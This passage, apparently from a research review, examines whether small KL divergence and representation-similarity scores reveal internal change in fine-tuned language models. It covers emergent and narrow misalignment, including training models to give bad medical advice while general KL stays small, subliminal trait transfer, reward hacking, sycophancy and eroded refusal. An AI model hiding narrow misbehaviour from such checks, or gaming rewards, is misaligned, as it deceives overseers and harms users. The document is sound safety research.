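Measurements of emergent misalignment are fragile. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reviews evidence that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers, and that the rate does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Kaczér and colleagues rescored a sample with a stronger judge and found the same ranking of defences, though the absolute rates shifted. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that the apparent cure was largely an effect of response length. It also found little evidence of a stable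 internal signature for emergent misalignment. The large reductions in the misalignment rate under a KL penalty are probably real, but they do not show that the penalty prevented a well-defined internal "misalignment" from forming.

### Choosing where the penalty applies

Researchers have also used the penalty to produce harmful behaviour that stays narrow. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update, they trained models on bad medical advice while a KL penalty kept the models' behaviour in other domains close to the original. The models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. The method worked even when they trained only a single vector added to the activations.

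KL measured only on general questions would be small for these models, so it would not reveal that training had made them give harmful medical advice. The same method could in principle confine bad behaviour to a much rarer subject.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that the general solution is more stable than the narrow one and more efficient, meaning that a smaller change to the weights produces it. One explanation, from a comment on *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, is that a narrowly misaligned model has to detect whether a prompt is medical and has a very high loss whenever it misses one, while a model that always gives bad advice avoids those errors.

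The narrow solution also does not last. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that the misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty. The penalty may have only suppressed a general tendency already present in the model, or the tendency may have formed only after the penalty ended and the data again favoured the easier, general solution. The spread alone does not show which happened. In both cases, the small KL on general questions was a poor guide to how the model would respond to more training.

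Developers rarely have data from every domain they want to protect. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven methods with only a small set of good examples. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to protect its other behaviour. They tried adding these examples to the training data, applying a KL penalty on them, and penalising internal change. The internal penalty was the mean squared difference between the model's and the reference model's representations of the good examples, at every hidden layer.

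Adding the examples did not prevent the spread, and giving them more weight reduced it but hurt performance on the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO, which uses preference pairs, gave the best trade-offs. No method fully preserved both the narrow behaviour and general alignment.

KL has an advantage over adding examples because it uses the reference model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, whereas SFT uses only the one token that appears there. With 300 examples, KL therefore provides much more information. This is true even when the reference model wrote the examples, although the ordinary SFT loss on them is then equal on average to KL(ρ‖π) plus a constant. If somebody else wrote the examples, SFT also pulls the model towards that person's style.

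The second experiment taught a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always right, so the model learned to agree and became more likely to confirm false claims about other mathematics, capital cities and medicine. The researchers then tried to prevent this with examples in which the assistant corrects a mistake about a capital city. The KL penalty and the penalty on representations both looked promising. The best results came from a method that removes the part of each training update that would affect the correction examples, although the error bars were wide with only six seeds per method.

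The penalty on representations showed some benefit here, while LDIFS showed none in the experiments of Kaczér and colleagues. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also compared activations on different data. LDIFS constrained activations on the harmful examples, where the model had to change to learn. Azarbal and colleagues constrained them on examples where the behaviour was supposed to stay the same, which seems a better place for either kind of constraint.

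The protection still depended on which topics the good examples covered. Only good examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about them. In a toy experiment, the researchers taught the Gemma model to choose a colour from a point's position and a word, then reversed the colours for words such as "happy" and "joyful". The model learned the reversal but no longer applied the original rule correctly to any other category of word. Adding training examples for one food word restored the rule for that word, but not for other foods. When the added examples covered five words from a category, the improvement began to spread to other categories. The experiment did not use a KL penalty, but a penalty applied to a small set of prompts could similarly fail to preserve behaviour on other prompts.

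### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Training data can transmit a trait without mentioning it. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates seemingly unrelated data like lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on these numbers becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect appears reliably only when the teacher and student share the same initial weights.

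The number sequences look ordinary to a person, but they must differ statistically from those of a teacher without the trait, or the student could not learn anything about owls from them. A disposition can therefore leave faint traces in a model's output probabilities, even on unrelated prompts. A KL measured on number sequences could in principle detect such a trace, but its value would not show that the trait involved owls.

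In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a KL penalty blocks the transfer. They used five chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The teacher was the same model as the student, but instructed to love a particular animal. It produced either number sequences or worked solutions to grade-school math problems, and the researchers removed any that mentioned the animal. The penalty, KL(ρ‖π) on the teacher's responses, stayed at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then declined steadily to zero.

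Fine-tuning on number sequences raised the probability of naming the target animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and 0.2 points with it. For mathematics solutions, the increases were 3.3 and 0.9 points. Mathematics accuracy rose by 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it, but the difference varied between models. Llama-3-8B gained 34.8 points without the penalty and 27.5 with it.

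Next, the researchers varied the penalty's timing. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics solutions written in French, and then measured how often it answered ordinary English questions in French:

| KL penalty | Answers in French, averaged over training | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Full strength in the first pass, then declining | 5.5% | 51.8% |
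| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |

Yanagisawa and colleagues conclude that an early penalty works better than a late one. The mathematics scores support this, but the French scores are less informative because they are averages over the whole of training. The 39.1% therefore includes two passes with no penalty and does not show how much French remained at the end.

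When the penalty applied only during the first pass, the model trained on French text for two further passes without it, yet hardly ever answered English questions in French. By contrast, the narrowly misaligned medical models' misbehaviour spread once the penalty ended. Whether the effect of a penalty lasts evidently depends on the trait or the training data, and nobody has established why. Yanagisawa and colleagues do not know whether early regularisation prevents internal representations of the trait from forming or works in some other way. They tried to transmit misalignment too but could not do so reliably, so their results concern harmless preferences and style.

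Timing can also matter in RLHF. Ackermann and colleagues' theory treats several updates to the reference model as equivalent to a single run with a weaker KL penalty. They found that the two approaches reached similar reward model scores, but the run with updates achieved a significantly higher true reward. Training procedures with the same theoretical optimum can therefore produce different models.

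### A penalty on the prompt alone

In all of these experiments, the penalty covered responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, applies it only to the prompt. During reinforcement learning, it penalises the KL between the two models' predictions for each prompt token. This is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task.

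On three tasks, standard training produced reward hacking in up to 100% of cases. With the prompt penalty, the rate stayed under 3%, and accuracy on the real task was at least as high. The researchers did not change the reward or the environment.

This may work because the representations a chat model uses to predict the user's prompt also feed into later positions through attention, the mechanism by which a token's computation draws on earlier tokens. Nobody uses the predictions themselves, but when the model begins its response, most of what it can use about the task comes from these representations.

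Standard reinforcement learning scores only the response, so training can change how the model represents the prompt in any way that raises the reward. For example, the model might come to represent a request to write a program that passes some tests mainly as a request to make the tests pass by any means. Such a change would probably also alter the model's predictions for the rest of the prompt, because the representation and the predictions depend on the same activations. Penalizing changes in those predictions would therefore discourage the change in representation.

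In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that training only on responses, with no loss on the prompts, still shifts how a model represents prompts. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on narrow harmful datasets and compared the models' activations on prompts before and after training. Activations for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts moved in similar directions, which could help explain how bad behaviour spreads from one subject to another. However, the study used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

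The prompt KL paper also reports experiments that changed the representations themselves, which give better evidence of cause than a correlation would. Transferring prompt activations from one model to another could transfer reward hacking or reduce it. Adding a steering vector to the activations on the prompt also gave better combinations of low hacking and high accuracy than adding one on the response.

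These experiments do not show that the KL penalty works only by preserving representations. A transformer uses the same weights for prompts and responses, so any penalty may restrain training as a whole. The high accuracy counts against this, because a general restraint would probably have slowed learning of the real task too. The penalty can also miss internal changes. Attention reads the representations in the earlier layers, and a change there can cancel out before it reaches the output. Even the last layer can change considerably while the KL stays small, as the four-token example in the previous section showed. Training on these three tasks apparently did not bypass the penalty in such a way.

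### Forgetting and KL without a penalty

Reinforcement learning can keep KL small even when β is zero. *RL's Razor* explains this with a simple case. Suppose a response is either right or wrong, and the reference model gives right answers with total probability ρ(S). Among all the policies that are always right, the one with the smallest KL discards the wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the right ones. Its divergence is

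KL(π‖ρ) = −ln ρ(S)

If the reference model is right a quarter of the time, this is 1.39 nats. A policy that always gave one particular right answer, to which the reference model assigns probability exp(−200), would be equally accurate but have a KL of 200 nats. Reinforcement learning tends towards the low-KL policy because it reweights responses the model already produces. SFT moves the model towards whatever its examples contain. The paper proves that an idealised form of reinforcement learning converges to the policy with the smallest KL, but the proof assumes conditions that neural networks generally do not meet.

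Experiments support this account. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, without a KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting of older skills than SFT. To find out why, they tried two other methods on the science questions. One trained only on the model's own correct answers and behaved like reinforcement learning. The other trained on both right and wrong answers from outside sources and behaved like SFT. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than whether training penalized wrong answers.

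The R² of 0.96 mentioned in the first section, for predicting forgetting from KL(ρ‖π), comes from a small image classifier. For the language models, R² was 0.71, which is still a strong relationship. The researchers used the classifier to test other possible predictors as well:

| Predictor of forgetting | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(ρ‖π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖ρ) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
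| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The classifier had learned to sort clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, and was then trained further on the digits alone. Many labelings were correct, since any even digit was an acceptable label for an even number. The researchers calculated which correct labels were closest in KL to the original model's outputs. When they used those labels for SFT, the classifier forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. This suggests that staying close in KL reduces forgetting whatever the training method.

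*RL's Razor* also compares the language models' representations with those of the original model, using random paragraphs from Wikipedia. Similarity to the original, measured by CKNNA (a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours), was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, although both models had similar accuracy on the new task. The method that changed the outputs less also changed the representations less, even on text unrelated to the training. The results of Elcock and colleagues are consistent with this.

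KL and internal change thus tend to rise and fall together in ordinary training, but only loosely. In the small classifier, KL predicted forgetting almost perfectly, while the size of the change in activations explained only about half the variance in forgetting. If the two had tracked each other closely, they would have predicted forgetting about equally well. The same amount of change in activations came with different amounts of forgetting, depending on the training method. Some of that change may have been harmless, because the researchers measured raw distances, which even a rotation can increase.

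These comparisons also mix large and small changes. SFT changes both outputs and representations a lot, and reinforcement learning changes both much less, which is enough to produce a correlation. But a developer who has measured a small KL needs to know how much the internals of models with that same small KL can vary. Finding out would require training many models to the same KL on the same prompts, with different data and rewards, and comparing their representations, which none of these experiments did.

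## CKA and RSA comparisons before and after post-training

Researchers can also use CKA, RSA or neighbour overlap to compare versions of a finished model from before and after a stage of training. Few of these studies measure KL, so most give only indirect evidence about what a small KL implies. But they show how far the representations of real models move during the kinds of training in which developers track KL.

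Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues used RSA in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) to compare BERT before and after fine-tuning. Training on question answering mainly changed the top layers, while training on grammatical parsing changed most of the model. Representations of sentences unlike the fine-tuning data changed less.

### Large gains in accuracy at a CKA near 1

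*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared three 8-billion-parameter models at three stages: the base model, the model after mid-training, and the model after RLVR. Mid-training used about 27 billion more tokens, with a large share of mathematics, code and science, and RLVR covered the same subjects. Granite-3.3 and LLaMA-3.1 are ordinary transformers, while Nemotron-H mostly uses Mamba layers in place of attention.

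The researchers gave every version the same 200 texts from each of three sources: Wikipedia, C4 (a collection of web pages), and GSM8K (a set of grade-school math problems). At each layer, they averaged each text's activations over its tokens and computed linear CKA on the resulting vectors. They then repeated the calculation on 20 random samples of 100 texts to check whether the scores depended on the choice of texts. For the comparison before and after reinforcement learning, the standard deviation was at most 0.0001.

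They also tested the models on 200 competition mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. The table gives the lowest CKA at any layer and on any source of text, and the share of correct attempts:

| Model | CKA, base to mid-trained | CKA, mid-trained to RLVR | Correct: base | Correct: mid-trained | Correct: after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.63 | 0.9997 | 16.9% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
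| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.71 | 0.9996 | 2.6% | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | 0.41 | 0.9993 | 66.6% | 61.6% | 83.0% |

Reinforcement learning barely changed CKA at any layer. The base model's CKA scores against the final model were almost the same as its scores against the mid-trained model, so nearly all of the measurable change happened before reinforcement learning began.

Mid-training changed different layers in different models. In Granite, CKA was lowest at the final layer, where it was 0.63 on mathematics problems and 0.89 on Wikipedia and web text. In Nemotron-H, CKA fell to 0.41 at layer 48 on mathematics problems and recovered to 0.75 at the final layer. LLaMA's lowest CKA was at layer 29, on web text.

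With 100 texts and 4,096 dimensions, the approximation by Murphy and colleagues gives a CKA of about 0.98 for two unrelated sets of random vectors, so a score near 1 could have been weak evidence of similarity. The high scores are more credible because mid-training produced much lower ones on the same texts, which shows that CKA could detect a large change in at least some layers.

However, CKA did not track accuracy. Mid-training reduced Nemotron-H's CKA to 0.41 while its accuracy fell by 5 percentage points. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy by 21 points and left CKA above 0.999. LLaMA's accuracy also rose by about 21 points, a relative increase of 50%, with almost no change in CKA.

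Whatever made the models better at mathematics must therefore barely affect CKA. By the formula given earlier, if a representation has ten equally strong directions, adding a feature with 9% of the variance of one of them would leave CKA at 0.9996, LLaMA's lowest score. Averaging over tokens hides even more change. The Qwen Pilot Team reproduced one model's gains by replacing about 4% of tokens. If training changes the representations of 4% of a text's tokens, the text's average moves only 4% as far as those tokens do, and this adds 0.16% of the variance that would be added if every token moved equally far. Runwal and colleagues also compared the models on mathematics problems and ordinary texts, whereas RLVR rewards the solutions a model writes.

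Even so, the result is evidence against a large hidden change. The rearranged four-token model described earlier had a CKA of 0.5 with the original. If reinforcement learning had rearranged the models' representations of ordinary texts that much, these comparisons would very probably have detected it.

### How far the outputs and weights moved

Runwal and colleagues compared CKA, weights, confidence and accuracy, but not KL. They used a KL penalty with β = 0.05 but gradually updated the reference model during training, so the penalty did not hold the policy to a fixed starting point. LLaMA's outputs clearly changed. The average log-probability it gave its own tokens rose from −0.38 to −0.27, so it became more confident.

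The limit on single events implies that raising the probability of a correct answer from 43.1% to 64.6% requires an average KL of at least 0.09 nats per response. LLaMA's median response had about 1,200 tokens, so the minimum is less than 0.0001 nats per token. The actual KL was probably much larger, but a gain of this size is possible in principle with a KL that most developers would consider negligible.

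Reinforcement learning also changed the weights little. It changed about 5% of them by more than 1%, compared with over 90% in mid-training. The total change was 580 times smaller than in mid-training for Granite and 370 times smaller for Nemotron-H.

The 5% figure may partly reflect rounding. *RL's Razor* also found that reinforcement learning seemed to leave most weights untouched, and traced this to bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits, in which many small updates round to nothing. Training in a more precise format gave identical performance but left no weights untouched. The updates also had full rank under every training method tested, so reinforcement learning did not confine its changes to a few directions in the weights.

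The size of a change in weights is a poor guide to its effects. Runwal and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. This changed the weights about as much as reinforcement learning after mid-training did, but the resulting models were far worse at reasoning. They also mid-trained Granite once with science data and once without. The weights moved almost equally far in both cases, but in considerably different directions (cosine similarity 0.52). After reinforcement learning, the version with science data answered 53% of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 36% for the version without it.

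### Coordinates, neighbours and linear probes

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a finer comparison in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* They expected a model with better reasoning to be a better starting point for an embedding model, which turns each text into a single vector for uses such as search. But when they built embedding models from four RLVR-trained models and from the same models before RLVR, scores on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.67 points within each pair.

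To find out why, they compared the models' representations at three levels: the individual coordinates, the arrangement of the inputs, and what a linear probe can read. They call this hierarchical representation similarity analysis. Their main SFT comparison was between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned from it. Their main RLVR comparison was between that fine-tuned model and an Nvidia model trained from it with unusually long RLVR. They compared the vector for every token at every layer instead of averaging over tokens. The text was mostly worked solutions to hard competition problems, all written by another model.

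For the coordinates, they found the rotation O that brings one model's representations closest to the other's. The squared entries in each row of O add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities. The score is

1 − (average entropy of the rows of squared entries) / log D

where D is the number of dimensions. It is 1 if every coordinate in one model matches a single coordinate in the other, and 0 if every coordinate corresponds to an equal mixture of all the others. Unlike CKA, this score detects a rotation even if the rotation has no effect on behaviour. Chan and colleagues also calculated it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects:

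| Training | Resulting model | Mathematical reasoning | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Prolonged RLVR | Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| RLVR | Polaris-4B-Preview | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| RLVR | Polaris-7B-Preview | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| RLVR | Qwen3-4B-PSR | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| RLVR | Qwen-2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| RLVR | Qwen-2.5-0.5B-SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.99 | 1.00 |

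Most RLVR runs preserved the coordinates far better than SFT did, but prolonged RLVR was the exception. Its score of 0.16 on mathematical reasoning is much closer to the SFT score than to any other RLVR score. Chan and colleagues still describe its rotation as nearly a one-to-one matching of coordinates, though elsewhere they acknowledge that the coordinates drift considerably under prolonged training. The length of training is a plausible cause, but the models also differ in size, data and training algorithm.

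The score depended heavily on the choice of text. On MMLU-Pro, it was 0.83 after prolonged RLVR, so a developer who tested only general exam questions would have concluded that the coordinates were mostly intact. Developers are also most likely to update the reference model during long runs, so the KL from the latest reference could be small even after a drift of this size.

At the second level, linear CKA fell under SFT and stayed high under RLVR, including prolonged RLVR. Chan and colleagues show these results as heat maps for every pair of layers and do not summarise them in a single score. They do give averages over layers for neighbour overlap. Their version divides the number of neighbours that appear in both models' lists by the number that appear in either:

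| Neighbours per token | After SFT | After prolonged RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

An overlap of 0.48 means two lists of ten share six or seven neighbours. Prolonged RLVR therefore replaced about a third of each token's ten nearest neighbours while CKA stayed high. After SFT, only one or two of the ten remained.

Some of this turnover may be trivial. If a token has many neighbours at almost the same distance, a tiny shift can change which ten are closest. The overlap shows that local structure changed, but judging how much of the change matters requires a baseline, such as two RLVR runs that differ only in their random seed.

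Chan and colleagues call the local change irreversible, based on an experiment that turned both models into embedding models by training them to give related texts similar vectors. This training brought the coordinates and the global arrangement closer together but did not restore the neighbours. For the prolonged RLVR pair, the coordinate score rose from 0.16 to 0.86, while the overlap for ten neighbours went from 0.48 to 0.47. "Persistent" would be a safer word than "irreversible", because the training was not designed to restore the original neighbours and a method that was might succeed.

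For the third level, they trained a linear probe to recognise the topic of news articles from the earlier model's representations, then applied it unchanged to the later model. The probe kept more of its accuracy across RLVR than across SFT. This test is stricter than training a new probe on the later model, since even a harmless rotation of the representations can break an old probe. It is also more relevant to a developer who wants to keep using an existing probe after further training. However, news topics are very broad categories, so a probe for a subtler property might still fail.

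Chan and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly teaches a model to use its existing representations differently, while SFT rebuilds them. Their comparisons support the claim about RLVR better than the claim about SFT. Different developers trained the models on different data and for different lengths of time, so the contrast may partly reflect how much training each model received. The embedding benchmark results for SFT are also mixed. In the one SFT pair they tested, fine-tuning lowered the score by 12 points on a multilingual benchmark but raised it by about 1 point on each of the other two.

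### Training in stages and the choice of reference model

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compares a base model with versions trained by SFT, by reinforcement learning, and by SFT followed by reinforcement learning, a sequence developers often use. All the models were given the same prompts, each paired with a truthful and a sycophantic answer. Reinforcement learning alone kept the representations largely within the region the base model already used. SFT moved them to a different region, and reinforcement learning after SFT left them closer to that new region than to the original.

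This agrees with what Runwal and colleagues found for mid-training. If the reference model is the SFT model, as is common in RLHF, a small KL and a CKA near 1 describe only the final stage. The largest internal change may have happened in the stage before, which neither figure measures.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the effects of SFT using CKA at each layer, the cosine similarity between representations before and after SFT, and the distance between their averages. Cosine similarity and the distance between averages can detect rotations and uniform shifts that CKA does not detect. If CKA stays high while the averages move apart, training has shifted the representations without rearranging them relative to one another.

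### Preference optimisation

Published comparisons of whole representation spaces have mostly covered RLVR and SFT, with much less evidence on RLHF and DPO. Chan and colleagues tested one model whose training was close to RLHF. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-7B on chat data with PPO, the algorithm behind much of RLHF. Chan and colleagues group it with the RLVR models, although most chat responses have no answer that a program can check. Its coordinate scores, 0.63 on mathematical reasoning and 0.99 on MMLU-Pro, were within the range of the ordinary RLVR models.

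*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tracks RankMe as Tülu 3.1, a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn. RankMe estimates how many directions a model's representations effectively occupy, so ten equally strong directions give a value of 10. It fell steadily during RLVR but not during SFT or DPO. The model's solutions to competition problems also became less varied during RLVR. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better than the DPO model when both had 16 attempts per problem, but worse when both had 256.

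RankMe can fall even when the CKA between a model's representations before and after training is near 1. Suppose the representations have one strong direction and 100 weak ones, each with 1% of the strong one's variance. RankMe is then 20. If training removes all the weak directions, RankMe drops to 1, but the CKA between the two versions is still 0.995. RankMe can also miss changes that CKA detects, because it describes one model at a time. Two models can have the same RankMe even if they arrange their inputs in completely different ways. The RankMe results for Tülu therefore do not show how much DPO rearranged its representations.

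Wu and Khosla's test design could help fill this gap, though they used it to compare separately trained models. They tested varied sentences and groups of sentences that share a meaning, a grammatical form or a task. Average RSA was 0.48 across varied sentences, 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning and 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form. They also compared one model's representations of ordinary sentences with another's representations of altered ones. Among alterations that kept most of the words, changes to logical scope (what a word such as "not" or "every" applies to) reduced similarity most. Running the same tests on a model before and after RLHF could show which distinctions training had changed, which a single score over varied text cannot show.

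### Studies that also measured KL

*RL's Razor* found that KL and representational change were both smaller after reinforcement learning than after SFT. The paper examined representations because a lower benchmark score may only mean that a model now formats its answers differently, whereas a change in how it represents Wikipedia paragraphs is harder to attribute to formatting.

*RL's Razor* reports a CKNNA of 0.94 after reinforcement learning, while Chan and colleagues found a neighbour overlap of 0.48. These results do not necessarily conflict, because Chan and colleagues' model was trained for much longer, and they compared single tokens of mathematical reasoning rather than general text. The measures also differ, since CKNNA counts only pairs that are near neighbours in both models, so losing a neighbour need not lower it.

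In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues report that a larger KL came with less internal change. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, once with reinforcement learning and once with SFT, and measured KL(ρ‖π) on other tasks. The reinforcement learning model had the larger KL, but it forgot less and kept more of the original model's internal mechanism.

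They looked for that mechanism among the model's 576 attention heads, the units that carry information from one token to another. They made an altered version of each chemistry question, for example by swapping the answer options. They then searched for a circuit, a small set of heads that could change the model's answer when those heads' activations came from the altered question. The original model's circuit contained 297 heads. The SFT model's circuit included 52% of those heads, and the reinforcement learning model's included 68%.

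The circuits are so large that they would overlap considerably by chance. A random set of heads the size of the SFT model's circuit (about 265) would include 46% of the original heads, and one the size of the reinforcement learning model's circuit (about 296) would include 51%. Retention was only about 6 percentage points above chance after SFT and 17 above it after reinforcement learning. Two searches on the same model might also find somewhat different heads, so part of the apparent loss could be noise.

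It is also unclear what the KL comparison isolates. Rojas Nunez and colleagues write that they applied reinforcement learning to the SFT model, but their training curves show both models starting with the whole original circuit. If the written description is right, reinforcement learning moved the outputs further from the original model while partly restoring the original circuit. *RL's Razor* used the same base model and similar science questions, yet found that reinforcement learning produced the smaller KL. It measured KL on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on older tasks, and this difference alone might explain why the two papers rank the methods differently.

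The experiment covers only the attention heads of one model. Still, it is the most direct evidence so far that when two models start from the same reference model, the one with the smaller KL divergence from that reference can have changed more internally.

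## Changes in the representation of particular dispositions

A disposition such as refusing harmful requests may depend on a small part of the representation that barely affects a similarity score over varied text. Researchers therefore also examine the parts related to refusal, honesty or political leaning directly. They rarely also measure KL. Their comparisons still show what changes inside a model when its behaviour changes, and whether a monitor built on the reference model still works on the trained one.

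### Harmful and harmless prompts

Training on harmless data can make a model less safe. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 worked examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The share of a set of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10% to 20% for the smaller model and from 13% to 25% for the larger one, while scores on reasoning benchmarks stayed roughly the same. By the limit on single events, a rise from 10% to 20% requires an average KL of only about 0.05 nats per response on harmful requests and none on other prompts. This fine-tuning probably moved the outputs much further.

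To find where the models had changed, the researchers compared each original model with its fine-tuned version twice at every layer, once on harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. They then divided the two CKA distances:

ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio above 1 means training rearranged the harmful prompts more than the harmless ones. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the ratio peaked in layers 20 to 26 of 36 and reached 2.27 at layer 23. In the larger model, the ratio was between 1.25 and 1.50 in layers 15 to 19, and between 0.70 and 0.91 in layers 21 to 27.

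The ratio does not show how large either change was. CKA scores of 0.999 and 0.99773 would also give a ratio of 2.27. Harmful requests may also be a narrower set than ordinary instructions, which by itself tends to lower CKA, but this difference alone would not easily explain why the ratio dropped below 1 in the larger model's later layers. A good control would be a fine-tuning run that left safety intact. If the ratio peaked there too, the peak would have little to do with safety.

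Zhu and colleagues also trained two linear probes at each layer, one to classify requests as harmful or harmless and the other to predict whether the model would refuse. After fine-tuning, the first probe was still 98% accurate, but the second did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer acts on the distinction.

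The second half of that conclusion is too strong, because the fine-tuned models still declined or failed to fulfil at least three quarters of the harmful requests. When one outcome is that common, it is also hard for a probe to beat always guessing it. The second probe may also have failed because the training examples contain long reasoning before each answer. The fine-tuned model's refusal may be determined partway through its reasoning, after the point that the probe reads.

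The researchers also computed a concept direction for refusal, the difference between the original model's mean activations on refusals and on compliant answers to the same 520 requests. In the larger model, fine-tuning moved the representations of harmful requests away from refusal in every layer of the peak. In the smaller model, the representations moved towards refusal in some layers and away from it in others, and the average shift was close to zero. Safety had nevertheless declined about as much as in the larger model, so movement along this direction does not fully explain the decline.

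Penalising that movement during training nevertheless restored safety in both models without lowering their reasoning scores. When the penalty covered only the peak layers, the shift could reappear in other layers, and the researchers then had to penalise those too. An internal penalty can thus miss changes in layers it doesn't cover, much as a KL penalty can miss them on prompts outside its coverage.

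Not every model lost safety while keeping its ability to reason. Zhu and colleagues did not find this combination in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, in Gemma or Ministral models about the size of the smallest Qwen, or in that smallest Qwen when trained on a different mathematics dataset. Safety did not necessarily hold in these cases. Reasoning got worse with the other dataset and with Ministral, and Gemma had mixed changes in safety and lower scores in competition mathematics.

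### Patching activations from one model into another

CKA can locate a change but cannot show whether it affects behaviour. Activation patching tests this directly. Researchers run two models on the same text, replace one model's activations at a chosen layer with the other's, and then run the remaining layers. If the output changes, the difference between the models at that layer affects the output.

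Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, patched activations between the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model and its instruction-tuned version. The test used 80 prompts, each with a response that people had preferred and one that they had rejected, and measured

margin = log p(preferred response) − log p(rejected response)

Patching the tuned model's activations into the base model raised the margin most in the middle layers, around layer 8 of 16. Patching early or late layers had little effect. At layer 9, patching in only the four strongest components of the tuned activations worked about as well as patching in all of them. Chaudhury concludes that preference tuning acts through a small part of the middle layers.

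The weak effect in late layers is puzzling. The last layer's activations and the unembedding together determine the output probabilities, so patching all of the tuned model's last-layer activations into the base model should reproduce almost the whole effect of tuning. A small effect would mean either that tuning had hardly changed the margin on these 80 pairs, or that the patch replaced only some of the activations. If tuning had hardly changed the margin, the large effect in the middle layers might come from joining the first half of one network to the second half of another.

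Chaudhury also ran a regression to find layers where the size of the shift predicts the gain in margin. The regression selected only layer 8, but with a negative coefficient, so larger shifts there went with smaller gains. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the tuned model came from SFT or DPO. These problems make the paper weak evidence that preference tuning in general is confined to the middle layers.

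In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used patching to compare how models handle facts before and after post-training. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced its representation of one token at one layer with the representation from a matching true statement about Paris. They measured how far this moved the model's judgement from "false" to "true". The tokens and layers where this worked were almost the same in Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training, with correlations of at least 0.979 on every dataset.

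Du and colleagues also patched representations across models. Representations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but those from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. They infer that post-training kept the old representations usable and added new ones. A monitor built on the base model might therefore still detect the old representations but miss the new ones.

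### Crosscoders and six ways to train on preferences

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features, which it picks from a learned dictionary of thousands. Each feature is a fixed direction, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts on which it is most active. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two models at once, so each feature has one vector for the base model and another for the trained model. Two numbers then describe what happened to a feature:

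- ρ = (length of the trained model's vector) / (sum of the two lengths)
- θ = the angle between the two vectors

If ρ is 0.5 and θ is 0, training did not change the feature. If the feature's vector keeps its direction but shrinks to half its length, ρ falls to one third. A ρ near 0 or 1 suggests a feature that only one of the models has. A large θ means the same feature now points in a different direction.

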